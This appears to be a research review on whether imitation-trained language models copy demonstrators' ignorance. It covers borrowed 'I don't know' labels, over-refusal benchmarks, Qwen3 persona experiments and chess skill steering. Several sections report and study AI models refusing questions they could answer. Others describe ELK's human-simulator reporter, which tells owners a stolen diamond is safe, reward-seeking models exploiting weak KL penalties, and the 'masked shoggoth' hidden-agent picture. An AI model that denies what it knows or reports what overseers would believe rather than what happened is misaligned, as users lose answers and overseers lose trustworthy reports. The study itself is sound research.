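These results provide little evidence about pure imitators, because today's leading language models have also gone through reinforcement learning, and the results don't show how much of the ability came from each stage. They do weaken one piece of evidence that Byrnes cited in March 2026, which was mathematicians' impression that language models hadn't produced useful new concepts. But Byrnes also allows that a model can combine existing ideas in new ways without learning anything new, and some proofs may need no more than that.

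### Chasing rewards while staying close to the copy

The main objection to rewarding results is that the reward may be wrong. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) notes that even rare differences between the reward and what the designers want can lead to very bad behaviour. Developers commonly respond by penalising the model for moving away from the imitator it started as. This seems to combine the safety of a copy with the ability that comes from rewards.

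The penalty is usually the KL divergence between the new model and the imitator, multiplied by a number $\beta$. The best policy under such a penalty has a simple form:

$$\pi^{*}(a\mid x)\propto\pi_{0}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the imitator and $r(a)$ is the reward for reply $a$. Take the imitator that responds to a Portuguese label with "I don't know" 98% of the time and a correct translation 2% of the time, and let a correct translation earn 1 point and "I don't know" earn 0. With $\beta=1$, the best policy translates the label only 5% of the time. With $\beta=0.25$ it does so 53% of the time, and with $\beta=0.1$ almost always. A penalty strong enough to keep the model close to its demonstrators therefore keeps their ignorance too.

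The penalty may also fail to keep the model safe. In an unfamiliar situation, a good statistical imitator gives strange actions some probability because it can't rule out that the person would take them. A reward-seeking model can then choose one of these actions and incur only a small penalty. If the imitator gives an action a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty for always taking it is only about $6.9\beta$ points. Cohen and colleagues show that for this reason the penalty isn't reliable when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor of the trusted person. They propose replacing that predictor with the imitator that asks for help, which gives a strange action almost no probability if even one of its leading models does. Nobody yet has a practical way to run that imitator at the scale of a language model.

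## Does training on other people's "I don't know" make a model deny what it knows?

In small models it does, sometimes drastically. One model reliably knew the answers to nearly half of a set of trivia questions, but after training on another model's "I don't know" replies, it denied knowing four in five of those answers. It is harder to tell whether such a model has copied the gaps in the demonstrator's knowledge or has only learned that "I don't know" is a common reply. Most of the relevant experiments were designed to answer other questions, so how to interpret them depends a good deal on the details of their designs.

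### Labels made from another model's knowledge

In 2024, Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a seven-billion-parameter assistant from Meta, to abstain when it doesn't know an answer. They asked it roughly 79,000 trivia questions ten times each and counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. They then fine-tuned it on one of its own correct answers for each known question and, for every other question, on a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond its knowledge. They tested the fine-tuned model on 11,313 new questions. Before fine-tuning, the model had known 45.05% of these by the same strict test and had hardly ever said "I don't know".

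They then repeated the training on the same questions with labels based on the answers of two other models about the size of Llama, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat, using each model's labels separately. The example answer was now "I don't know" wherever the other model had failed the test, whether or not Llama knew the answer. Questions that Llama knew but refused made up 19.24% of the test set when it was trained with its own labels, 27.68% with Mistral's and 36.37% with Baichuan's. Dividing these figures by 45.05%, the share of the test set that Llama knew, gives the first column below.

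| Whose knowledge the labels reflect | Known questions refused | Unknown questions refused | Wrong answers (share of all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's own | 43% | 84% | 6.0% |
| Mistral's | 61% | 92% | 3.3% |
| Baichuan's | 81% | 97% | 1.7% |

With Baichuan's labels, Llama answered only 8.85% of the test questions correctly, compared with 28.57% with its own labels.

The strict test is probably part of the reason the top row shows 43% even though the demonstrator and the learner knew the same things. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of being right ten times in a row, so two questions it knows equally well can easily get opposite labels. The model then learns to abstain on some questions it would answer correctly almost every time. When Cheng and colleagues required fewer right answers out of ten, the training set contained fewer "I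 don't know" labels and Llama abstained less.

In the same study, the team also trained a larger model, Llama-2-70b-chat. The version that best predicted the labels on held-out examples, as measured by loss, wrongly refused many questions the model could answer, so the team used the version from the end of training instead. They suspected that the model's earlier training as an assistant caused these refusals.

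### Refusing more often, or choosing worse

The comparison between own and borrowed labels is seriously confounded. The borrowed sets contained more refusals than Llama's own set, and Cheng and colleagues give this as the reason Llama refused so often. A model that had learned only a general rate of refusal would also have refused more, without learning which facts Mistral or Baichuan lacked. Such a rate can even carry over to another subject, as it did from medicine to mathematics in Jha and colleagues' Granite model.

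The published figures allow a rough check. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, separates how readily someone says "no" from how well they choose when to say it. Its usual measure of choosing well is

$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(\text{share of unknown questions refused})-\Phi^{-1}(\text{share of known questions refused})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that refused at random would score 0. Llama scores 1.18 with its own labels, 1.13 with Mistral's and 0.95 with Baichuan's.

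So Llama chose which questions to refuse almost as well with Mistral's labels as with its own, and somewhat worse with Baichuan's. With Baichuan's labels, it refused 97% of the questions it didn't know and 81% of those it did. If it had kept its original score of 1.18 and only become more willing to refuse, it would have refused about 74% of the questions it knew by the time it refused 97% of those it didn't. By this estimate, a general reluctance to answer explains about 31 of the 38 percentage points by which false denials rose, and worse choices explain the other seven.

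This calculation assumes that the model's inclination to refuse follows the same bell curve for known and unknown questions, and each score comes from a single training run. The calculation could also miss some copying, because models of similar size tend to know many of the same popular facts. A learner that copied Baichuan's gaps exactly would therefore still refuse unknown questions more often than known ones.

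A better experiment would remove the confound by discarding examples from the Baichuan-labeled set until it had the same share of refusals as Llama's own set. The experimenter would fine-tune one copy of Llama on each set, then split the test questions that Llama knew by whether Baichuan also knew them. Suppose the copy trained on Llama's own labels refused 35% of the questions both models knew and 50% of those only Llama knew. Some difference is likely even without copying, because questions Baichuan can't answer tend to be harder for Llama too. If the copy trained on Baichuan's labels refused 35% and 90%, it would have learned to refuse the questions Baichuan didn't know. If it refused 50% and 65%, it would only have become more likely to refuse in general. Cheng and colleagues reported totals for each training set, which can't distinguish these cases.

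Training Llama on pairs of replies, after some fine-tuning on its own labels, reduced the false denials. For a question it knew, the better reply was its right answer and the worse one was "I don't know". For a question it did not know, "I don't know" was better than its wrong answer. Right answers rose from 28.57% to 39.30% of the test set, but justified refusals fell from 46.19% to 38.59%, so some of the gain came from answering more often whether or not it knew the answer. On a harder set of questions that people had typed into Google, the same training gave more right answers than plain fine-tuning but a lower total of right answers and justified refusals, 66.51% against 69.92%.

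### A smaller model that learned from a larger one

In *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, Wee and Baghdadi (2024) state the hypothesis that a model learns to guess when the demonstrator knows more than it does, and learns to withhold answers when the demonstrator knows less. They tested only the first case.

They asked two Meta models, LLaMA 7B and the larger LLaMA 13B, a set of trivia questions. If a model's answer was right, it became the training example, and if not, the example was "I don't know". They fine-tuned one copy of the small model on its own examples and another on the large model's, and tested both on 17,524 new questions. These are the averages over versions trained for one, two, three, four and five passes through the data:

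| Labels used to train LLaMA 7B | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 7,043 | 704 | 9,777 |
| LLaMA 13B's | 7,830 | 1,491 | 8,202 |

Wee and Baghdadi take the doubling of wrong answers as confirmation that a better-informed demonstrator teaches a model to guess. But they acknowledge that the large model's examples probably contained fewer "I don't know" replies. That could have made the trained model more willing to answer in general, which would also produce more wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues' study has the same confound in the opposite direction.

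The model trained on the larger model's labels abstained about 1,570 fewer times than the copy trained on its own labels, and half of the replies it gave instead were right. These were new questions, so the model can hardly have learned the answers during fine-tuning. It must have known many of them already, and the copy trained on its own labels was abstaining on questions it could have answered. A better-informed demonstrator therefore reduced false denials in this case, but it also led to one extra wrong answer for every extra right one.

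The reverse experiment would fine-tune LLaMA 13B on LLaMA 7B's labels, with the same control for the number of refusals. Cheng and colleagues' borrowed labels come closer to this case, since some were "I don't know" on questions where the learner knew the answer. But the demonstrators, Mistral and Baichuan, were the learner's peers rather than weaker models. They might also have failed the ten-out-of-ten test on some questions they would usually have answered correctly, because their sampled answers varied more.

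### Copying someone who feels incapable

A model can also learn to deny what it knows from demonstrations that contain no factual questions. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026, *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*) trained models on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. They took the idea from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck, whose theory underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck argued that people's beliefs about themselves, such as that they are incapable, shape how they react to events, how they explain them and whether they decide to try.

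OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the reactions. It was given 343 combinations of a situation and a question such as "What went through your mind?", and replied to nearly all of them as someone who held each of six beliefs, including that they were incapable and that they were capable. Wu and colleagues then trained a separate version of each model on the replies for each belief. The incapable and capable versions were trained on the same situations and questions, so they differed only in the kind of person they had copied.

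To test the effect on factual questions, they added "I don't know" as an option to 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues' test of common misconceptions. They measured the probability that each version assigned to this option, and looked separately at the questions that both versions answered correctly without it.

| Model | Questions both versions answered correctly | Probability of "I don't know", incapable version | Probability of "I don't know", capable version |
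|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, first run | 389 | 9.8% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second run | 389 | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, third run | 391 | 12.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 461 | 20.3% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 485 | 14.7% | 3.6% |

On questions that both versions could answer, the incapable version was 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely as the other to choose "I don't know". The two versions knew about the same amount, since their overall accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points when "I don't know" was not an option.

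The incapable versions are very unlikely to have copied the phrase "I don't know", which appeared in only four of their 343 training replies. It appeared in five of the replies written from the belief of being worthless, yet those replies had a smaller effect on abstention. Only three of the 173 situations involved knowing something or taking a test. The models seem to have picked up a trait of the speaker that shows in remarks about buses and also affects how the speaker answers questions, so removing every "I don't know" from such data would not remove the effect.

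None of the earlier rules describes this behaviour, because the abstentions depend on how able the speaker feels, not on what the demonstrator or the learner knows. GPT-4o wrote both sets of replies, so the two demonstrators did not differ in knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that imitation can make a model deny more of what it knows, but here the model copies low confidence.

The effect may be smaller than it looks. Even the incapable versions gave "I don't know" a probability of only 10% to 20%, and Wu and colleagues measured probabilities for fixed options, not written replies. They compared the two trained versions with each other, so part of the gap may come from the capable version abstaining less than the original model. Choosing the right option once is also a far weaker test of knowledge than giving ten right answers in a row. In Gemma, the beliefs of being worthless and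 unlovable raised abstention by 7.4 and 6.2 percentage points across all questions, compared with 11.9 for being incapable, which suggests that general negativity accounts for part of the effect there.

Wu and colleagues also tried putting the belief in a prompt, without any training. This made three of the four models more likely to choose "I don't know". For the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the rate of choosing it rose only about two percentage points with the best prompt, compared with 15.8 after training. If describing a character is often enough to produce the effect, the training may work largely by teaching the model which character to play.

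Other parts of the study used a questionnaire about reactions and beliefs. Replacing some of the training replies with ones written from different beliefs weakened the target belief more than replacing them with neutral ones did. A developer who hires many writers with different temperaments might therefore pass on less insecurity than one who relies on a single insecure writer. Presenting the same sentences as the thoughts of another person, Sam, still shifted the models' own answers, though less than training on them as the models' own replies did. Wu and colleagues did not repeat these variations with the factual questions, so their effect on abstention is unknown.

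### Needless refusals with no known demonstrator

Many models refuse questions they could answer, and people outside the developer usually cannot tell why, because finished assistants have gone through several stages of training on data that developers rarely publish. Measurements of these models can show how common such refusals are, but not whether imitation caused them.

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, tested whether models refuse the questions they would get wrong. They gave 16 models factual questions and allowed them to refuse, then repeated the refused questions with an instruction to answer every one. If a model refuses only questions it can't answer, nearly all of its forced answers should be wrong. From the results they estimated a *Refusal Index*, the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability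 of getting it wrong. The index is 1 when a model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 when its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 difficult factual questions, the index ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for two Claude models, whose refusals tracked their errors best. Pan and colleagues do not say how many of the forced answers were right, but their figures allow an estimate for Claude Sonnet 4, one of those two models. It refused 85% of the questions and answered about 9% correctly. With an index of 0.52, their statistical model implies that it would have answered roughly a quarter of all the questions correctly if it had attempted every one. That means it could have correctly answered about a fifth of the questions it refused. Some of those answers would be lucky guesses, so this is an upper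 estimate of how often it denied real knowledge.

In one part of this study, Pan and colleagues used a mild form of imitation to vary how often models refused. They wrote four prompts, each with ten worked examples. The least cautious prompt contained no refusals, and the most cautious contained six. For example, the least cautious prompt gave 2008 as the year Baleka Mbete became South Africa's deputy president, while the most cautious marked the same question as unanswered. The most cautious prompt therefore showed the model a demonstrator who did not answer questions that the model might well have been able to answer.

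In five models that Pan and colleagues examined closely, the more cautious prompts produced many more refusals and far fewer right answers, a drop equal to 80% of the average level of right answers. The Refusal Index changed little in most of the models and rose only slightly on average. The prompts differed in their instructions as well as their examples, so the examples may not explain the whole effect. But the result resembles that for Llama with Mistral's labels, where refusals became much more frequent but were about as well targeted as before.

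Training a model directly to abstain can have the same effect. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested models on questions about the video game Minecraft, with passages from a copy of an online guide that they could search. The copy contained the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 were about features that the guide first covered after the date of that copy, so the right response was to admit not knowing.

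Three of the models had been fine-tuned to abstain when they should. One of these, Trust-Align 3B, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, while models without this training attempted between 78.7% and 99.9%. The search had found the relevant passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so missing passages can explain only a small part of the questions Trust-Align left unanswered. All three fine-tuned models also gave up correct answers. Their results were close to the best trade-offs between answering and abstaining that other models already achieved, and Thakur and colleagues say the fine-tuning did not improve on those trade-offs.

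This comparison shows that a model can score very well on admitting ignorance even though it has become much less useful, which a test made up entirely of unanswerable questions would not have revealed. It does not show that the models copied anyone's ignorance, because Thakur and colleagues did not vary what the demonstrators knew.

Their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show that needless refusals can appear even when the training is held fixed. The model can be run with or without reasoning before it answers. It attempted 78.7% of the answerable questions without reasoning and 96.0% with it, and its average score on the questions it attempted was about 72% to 73% in both cases. Reasoning therefore seems to have led it to attempt many questions it had been declining unnecessarily, and to do about as well on them as on the rest. The weights were the same in both cases, so the difference cannot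 come from copying a different demonstrator.

Reasoning also reduced Gemini's rate of correct abstention from 87.7% to 73.7%. Its effect on other models varied, and some became better at abstaining when they should. Evaluators would therefore need to keep the prompt and reasoning setting the same before and after fine-tuning to tell whether the training taught a model to abstain on questions it can answer.

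### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

Research on the inner workings of models may explain why it is so easy to make them refuse more often. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it answers simple questions. They looked for features, patterns of internal activity that researchers can link to a recognisable concept. One group of features, which represented being unable to answer, was active by default when a user asked the assistant a question, and the model answered only if something suppressed them.

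When Claude was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features associated with known names and known answers became active and suppressed its default of declining to answer, and it answered basketball. When it was asked about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognize, the default stayed active and it declined. The researchers then changed the features artificially. They could make Claude decline the question about Jordan, whose sport it knew, and invent a sport for Batkin.

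The mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact it was asked for. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model did not have a correct answer ready. The opposite error should also be possible, where a model has learned a fact about someone but refuses to answer because the name is too obscure to switch the refusal off. The model would then over-abstain without having imitated an ignorant demonstrator.

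In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) report a similar mechanism in Google's Gemma 2 models. In the base models, before any training as an assistant, they found internal directions that distinguished known from unknown films, songs, cities and athletes. The same directions affected refusals in the chat versions. Strengthening the direction for unknown names made a chat model refuse questions about names it knew, while strengthening the one for known names made it more likely to invent facts about names it did not know. It appears that pretraining produced a signal of familiarity and that later training attached refusals to it.

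This is encouraging for developers who want a model to abstain only when it doesn't know the answer, since the signal it needs already exists. If the "I don't know" examples mostly concern unfamiliar names, fine-tuning only has to connect that signal to the response. Borrowed labels disrupt this because they also attach "I don't know" to names the model recognises. Training could fit such examples by strengthening the default refusal, so that only the most familiar names suppress it. The model would then refuse more often for all names, but still most often for unfamiliar ones.

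That is roughly what Llama did with Mistral's labels. It would also fit Wu and colleagues' results if a belief in being incapable strengthened the default for all questions. On their questionnaire, adding a single direction to an untrained model's internal activity reproduced 30% to 60% of the shift that training caused, so it seems that a simple change can adjust a broad disposition of this kind. But neither team looked for the refusal mechanism in its models, so the connection remains a conjecture.

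If a demonstrator's gaps follow a topic, such as insects, the model could instead learn to keep the refusal active whenever a question mentions insects, even a familiar species, without becoming more reluctant in general. The trivia questions in Cheng and colleagues' study were a poor test of this because they covered a mixture of subjects, and the other models' failures were not deliberately concentrated in one. An experimenter could replace a demonstrator's correct answers on one subject with "I don't know", then compare the trained model's answers to new questions on that subject with its answers to equally familiar questions on others.

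## Does an assistant simulate a less knowledgeable speaker or use all it knows?

A prompt describing someone who felt incapable often made Wu and colleagues' models more likely to say "I don't know". Every assistant speaks as some kind of character, usually one its developer has named and described. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026) sets out two hypotheses about where that character's answers come from.

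Under the predictor hypothesis, the model works out what the character would say, given what the character knows and wants. If it predicts that the character would make a mistake, it writes the mistake, even when that works against the character's aims. Under the just-persona hypothesis, the model pursues the character's aims using everything it has learned. No separate predictor exists behind the character, so the character knows everything the model knows.

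Suppose a museum runs a chatbot guide named Otto. The model behind it knows a lot about Roman coins, but has read many documents saying that Otto never studied the ones in the museum. A visitor asks how old one of the museum's coins is. If the model were predicting what Otto would say, it would say it doesn't know, because Otto wouldn't know. If the model were just Otto, it would use what it knows to date the coin, because Otto wants to help visitors.

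The two hypotheses make the same predictions whenever the model expects the character to know everything the model knows. Developers tend to describe their assistants as well informed, so most conversations can't be used to distinguish the hypotheses. To test them, an experimenter has to find or create a subject on which the model expects the character to know less than the model does.

The question also matters for safety, because if something behind the character chose its words, it might have aims of its own that developers would find hard to detect or change. Anthropic's 2026 account of what it calls the persona selection model contrasts two pictures of what lies behind an assistant. In one, the model is a "masked shoggoth", a monster that plays the assistant for its own reasons. In the other, it resembles an operating system that runs a simulation of the assistant and has no purpose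 beyond making the simulation realistic. A model of the second kind could still copy a character's ignorance, but it would have no motive to hide anything.

### A reporter that tells people what they would believe anyway

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar choice with a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan. A second part, the reporter, uses the first part's computations to answer people's questions. Under some plans, a thief swaps the diamond for a fake and the camera shows nothing wrong. To predict the video correctly, the system presumably has to represent the swap. The owner asks whether the diamond is still there.

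A *direct translator* puts what the system has worked out into human terms, and correctly answers no. A *human simulator* gives the answer a person watching the video would reach, which is yes.

Training a reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence does not ensure that it will be honest. Suppose a weak AI runs the vault, so that any tampering would be obvious on camera. What people believe is then also what happened, so an honest reporter and one that reports what people would believe give the same answers and have the same loss. Nobody can say in advance which one training would find.

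Mistakes in the labels push training further towards the simulator, because it predicts them and the translator doesn't. Suppose people mislabel 1% of the videos. A perfect simulator has a loss of about zero. A translator that can't tell which videos people will get wrong does best by always giving the wrong answer a probability of 1%, for an average loss of 0.056. The difference is small, but collecting more labels doesn't remove it. Removing every mistake would remove this pressure towards the simulator but wouldn't create any towards the translator.

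In an ordinary assistant, a human simulator would say "I don't know" where the demonstrator would not know the answer. The simulator in the vault example is more dangerous because it tells the owner that the diamond is safe.

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training would find the translator. The system already represents what is going on, so reporting that may be the most natural way to answer. A simulator also needs a model of how people reason. A language model may need to learn little more to do this, because predicting human writing has already given it a good deal of practice at modelling people. Christiano and colleagues were looking for any plausible way training could fail, and didn't try to estimate how likely failure was.

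### Training Qwen3 on reports of its own mistakes

The Qwen3 experiments deliberately created a gap between what the model knows and what its character believes. Qwen3-32B is a 32-billion-parameter assistant from the Chinese company Alibaba. For each experiment, the researchers generated about 20,000 documents, averaging 1,000 tokens, that described Qwen as believing something false and also gave the truth. One set described Qwen as wrongly thinking that an enzyme complex, pyruvate dehydrogenase, can work without lipoic acid. The researchers mixed the documents with twice as many ordinary web pages and fine-tuned the model on the mixture once. The training included no demonstrations of Qwen making the mistake, so the model could not learn it by direct imitation.

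They then asked 16 questions, four times each. Half were about what Qwen believes and half about the biochemistry itself. Another language model scored how strongly each answer reflected the false belief. They ran this test without a system prompt (instructions that a developer places before the conversation) and with four different ones. The first said "You are Qwen3", the second described Qwen at length, the third asked the model to role-play Qwen3 as well as it could, and the fourth said "You are Claude". The Claude prompt served as a control, because a model that had simply learned bad biochemistry from the documents would make the same mistake when told it was Claude.

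Under every prompt, the model said that Qwen had this false belief. When asked about the biochemistry itself, it made the mistake more often when it was prompted as Qwen than when it was prompted as Claude or given no prompt, and most often in role-play. The researchers picked a pair of answers to show the contrast. As Qwen, the model denied that the enzyme complex needs lipoic acid and invented "recent research" to explain how the complex works without it, while as Claude it described the mechanism correctly.

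Results for other harmless mistakes were mixed. Two more errors about biochemistry followed the same pattern, but an error about haemoglobin hardly appeared under the Qwen prompts. The model said that the Great Wall of China is visible from space just as often when prompted as Claude, perhaps because the misconception is so common.

A model can also learn to refuse harmless questions from a description of a character, without seeing any examples of refusal. After training on documents that said Qwen refuses innocent questions about China, the model refused more often when prompted as Qwen than under the other prompts. In one hand-picked example, it wouldn't suggest gifts for a funeral in Beijing as Qwen, although it gave a helpful list as Claude.

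#### Less adoption when the mistake could hurt someone

The model adopted dangerous mistakes much less readily than harmless ones. One set of documents said that Qwen thinks nickel carbonyl, a highly toxic compound, forms only in industrial conditions, although it can form at room temperature. The model repeated this error less than the harmless ones. It showed little sign of adopting false beliefs about the dangers of diethyl ether and hydrofluoric acid. When the documents said that Qwen thinks laundry detergent pods are safe to eat, the model hardly ever agreed except in role-play.

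A pure predictor would not avoid harming the user, so this result favours the just-persona hypothesis, or at least a predictor with some values. The harmful beliefs may also have been less plausible, but the researchers doubt that this explains much, because earlier work had trained far stranger beliefs into models. A reader of the study proposed that a predictor might be combined with a filter that blocks false or dangerous statements. Because that would produce the same result, the reader suggested testing harmless traits that no developer would have trained against, such as favourite colours. One of the study's smaller experiments comes close to this test. After training on documents which said that Qwen uses the name "Thorne" very often, the model did so when prompted as Qwen. That fits the idea that a model readily acts out what it has read about its character when nothing else in its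 training discourages it.

#### No adoption from documents in the prompt

The researchers also put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them. The model then described Qwen as having the false belief but did not make the mistake itself, whichever system prompt they used. This is weak evidence because the prompt held at most 30,000 tokens of documents, against about 20 million in training, and the researchers admit that the set-up was crude. In it, a user sent the model documents about its own odd behaviour, asked whether they were all in English, and then asked about biochemistry.

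Letting the model reason before answering slowed the effect of training. With reasoning, the model took more than 3,000 steps to reach the level of mistakes it had reached by step 500 without reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash had also attempted more questions when it reasoned first. In both cases, reasoning may give the model's own knowledge more chance to affect the reply.

#### Facts from after the cutoff

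The experiment closest to copied ignorance concerned the knowledge cutoff, the date a model's training data end. The researchers trained Qwen3 on true facts from about 2025, such as Mark Carney's victory in the Canadian election, and on documents that explained what a knowledge cutoff is and said that Qwen3's was October 2024. Qwen3 as described could not know who won that election, so a model predicting how Qwen3 would answer should refuse to say, even though it had learned the result.

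| System prompt | Questions refused after training |
|---|---|
| "You are Qwen3" | 5% |
| Long description of Qwen | 6% |
| Role-play as Qwen3 | 17% |
| "You are Claude" | 2% |
| None | 0% |

This order fits the predictor hypothesis, but the numbers are tiny. Before the model learned the facts, it refused between 36% and 56% of the time, depending on the prompt. Once it knew an answer, it nearly always gave it, even when answering as Qwen. The model may also never have fully absorbed the claim that its knowledge stops in 2024, since remembering an election in 2025 is good reason to doubt it.

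The difference between 5% and 2% is also weak evidence. The test covered only 11 events, and the researchers counted every refusal, including those that didn't mention a cutoff. The long prompt told Qwen to acknowledge its limits when asked about events after January 2025, so some of its refusals may have come from following that instruction. If so, the instruction had little effect, because the one-line prompt produced almost as many refusals.

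#### A negative result, and another way to explain it

The researchers had thought the model might plausibly adopt the false beliefs much more strongly, and they regard the outcome as a negative result. They think Qwen3-32B behaves somewhat like a predictor but "is mostly well described as just being Qwen-3". The cutoff test supports this view well, but the model's moderate adoption of harmless false beliefs is harder to dismiss.

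But even adopting that identity may have nothing to do with prediction. A model could treat "You are Qwen3" as a request to behave like the Qwen described in its training data. It might then make the mistakes because it was following the developer's instruction. Companies train assistants to play characters on request. The researchers quote Anthropic's published principles for Claude, which allow a business to give it another name and personality and have it decline certain questions.

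They find this explanation very plausible, and the 0% refusal rate without a system prompt gives it some support. Qwen3 is Qwen with or without a system prompt, so if it were always predicting its own persona, it shouldn't need a prompt to identify it as Qwen. But without that prompt, the model may be less certain which character it is playing.

The researchers propose separating the two explanations by training the model to identify as Qwen without a system prompt, then asking it the same questions. Mistakes should become rarer if they came from following an instruction, but more common if they came from prediction, because the training would strengthen the model's identification as Qwen. The researchers had not run this test. They note that the cause may not matter much to users, since companies often deploy assistants with long system prompts like the one in the study.

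When developers do ask for ignorance, many models simulate it poorly. For *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) wrote scenes containing facts that a character couldn't know. In one, a game character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish where a mirror is hidden. Across 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, characters used such facts 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and 72 points more often when they couldn't hear the speech at all. Yet most of the models answered correctly when asked what the character could perceive. Five of six commercial models rarely leaked hidden facts, but changing the prompt's format raised the rate to 13 and 21 points above guessing in two of the six. Zhang's most reliable remedy was to keep the hidden fact out of the model's input. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*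 (Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues, 2026) gave three small models roles from kindergartener to university teacher. The models still correctly answered 81% to 90% of the questions above their role's level. Telling them to reply "idk" to such questions reduced this to 37% and 43% in two models and barely affected the third.

### A chess model that plays down to its opponents' level

There is better evidence that models match a demonstrator's skill when they have had no training as an assistant. Researchers generally regard such models as predictors, and a good predictor of human behaviour needs to estimate who is acting. In chess, for example, the chance that a player will make move $a$ depends on how good the player is:

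$$P(a\mid\text{game})=\sum_{k}P(a\mid\text{position},k)\,P(k\mid\text{game})$$

Here $k$ is a level of skill, and $P(k\mid\text{game})$ is the probability of that level given the moves so far. Suppose that strong players find the best move in a position 80% of the time and weak players 30%. If the two kinds are equally likely, a good predictor gives the best move a probability of 55%. If the game so far is full of blunders and the player is 95% likely to be weak, the probability falls to about 33%. To calculate either number, the predictor needs an estimate of what strong players would do.

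Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found an estimate of player skill inside a language model and changed it. He trained two small models to predict the next character in the records of 16 million Lichess games. He then trained a simple classifier to predict from the models' internal activity whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050. For the larger model, it was right 90.5% of the time. The same method was right 69.3% of the time on an untrained network of that size, so not all of the accuracy comes from what the model learned.

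Next, Karvonen averaged the model's internal activity over 2,000 games between strong players and over 2,000 between weak ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gave a direction that stood for skill. He added it to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model played 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, which has a rating of about 1300. These are the larger model's scores, with a draw counting as half a win:

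| Start of the game | No change | Skill estimate raised | Skill estimate lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

When games began from the standard position, raising the skill estimate did little. Karvonen suggests that the average player in the data, rated 1690, was already better than the model could be, so the model had little unused ability. Games that open with twenty random moves look as if very weak players are playing, and the classifier labelled 99.4% of them low skill. Raising the estimate in these games multiplied the model's score by 2.6. Adding one fixed direction can hardly have taught the model any chess, so it must already have been able to play better than it did.

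The intervention recovered about half of the difference between the two kinds of game. The rest could be due to unfamiliar positions or to a crude intervention. The results for lowering the estimate are less informative than those for raising it, because almost any interference can make a player worse but is much less likely to make one better by accident. Karvonen did check that the model still made legal moves more than 98% of the time, which rules out the most severe damage.

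Majority voting would not correct this problem, because the likeliest move for a supposed beginner is still a beginner's move.

### Bad code that leads to more bad code

OpenAI's Codex seems to have done something similar. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* tested it on 158 short programming problems, and the researchers wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 of them. Codex attempted each problem after seeing three others, with either correct solutions or the wrong ones. It wrote worse code after the wrong ones, even though the mistakes were in separate functions that it did not have to build on. An instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

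Even with no examples, Codex did worse than it could, which suggests that correct examples helped by making a competent author seem more likely. The gap in performance between good and bad examples grew with model size. McKenzie and colleagues explain that larger models wrote more correct code even after buggy examples, but that performance improved less with size than it did after clean examples.

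The Codex paper says that public code is full of mistakes like those in its buggy examples, such as counting one item too many. It says this in response to the objection that the examples might be so unusual that they confuse the model, leaving it unable to write good code rather than disposed to write bad code.

Later work suggests several other reasons why a model might reproduce bugs. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), four models had to finish functions whose opening lines contained a possible bug. On one set of problems, their success rates fell from 41.1–54.9% with sound openings to 0.5–3.1% with the potentially buggy ones. They would have scored 3.9–9.3% by discarding the opening and starting again. The paper's explanation, which doesn't require the models to estimate the author's skill, is that they overlook small changes and continue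 the usual pattern, or can't find a way around the bug.

Models can also memorize particular bugs. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) cut off real Java programs just before a line that had once contained a bug and had seven models continue them. On average, the models wrote about as many buggy lines as correct ones, and 44% of the buggy lines were identical to the historical mistake (83% for GPT-4o). A model that was only imitating a careless programmer probably wouldn't reproduce exactly the same error so often. But memorization can't fully explain the bugs. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that models wrote the buggy version of a line more often than the fixed one regardless of what was in their training data, and that the tendency was strongest when the data contained only the buggy version.

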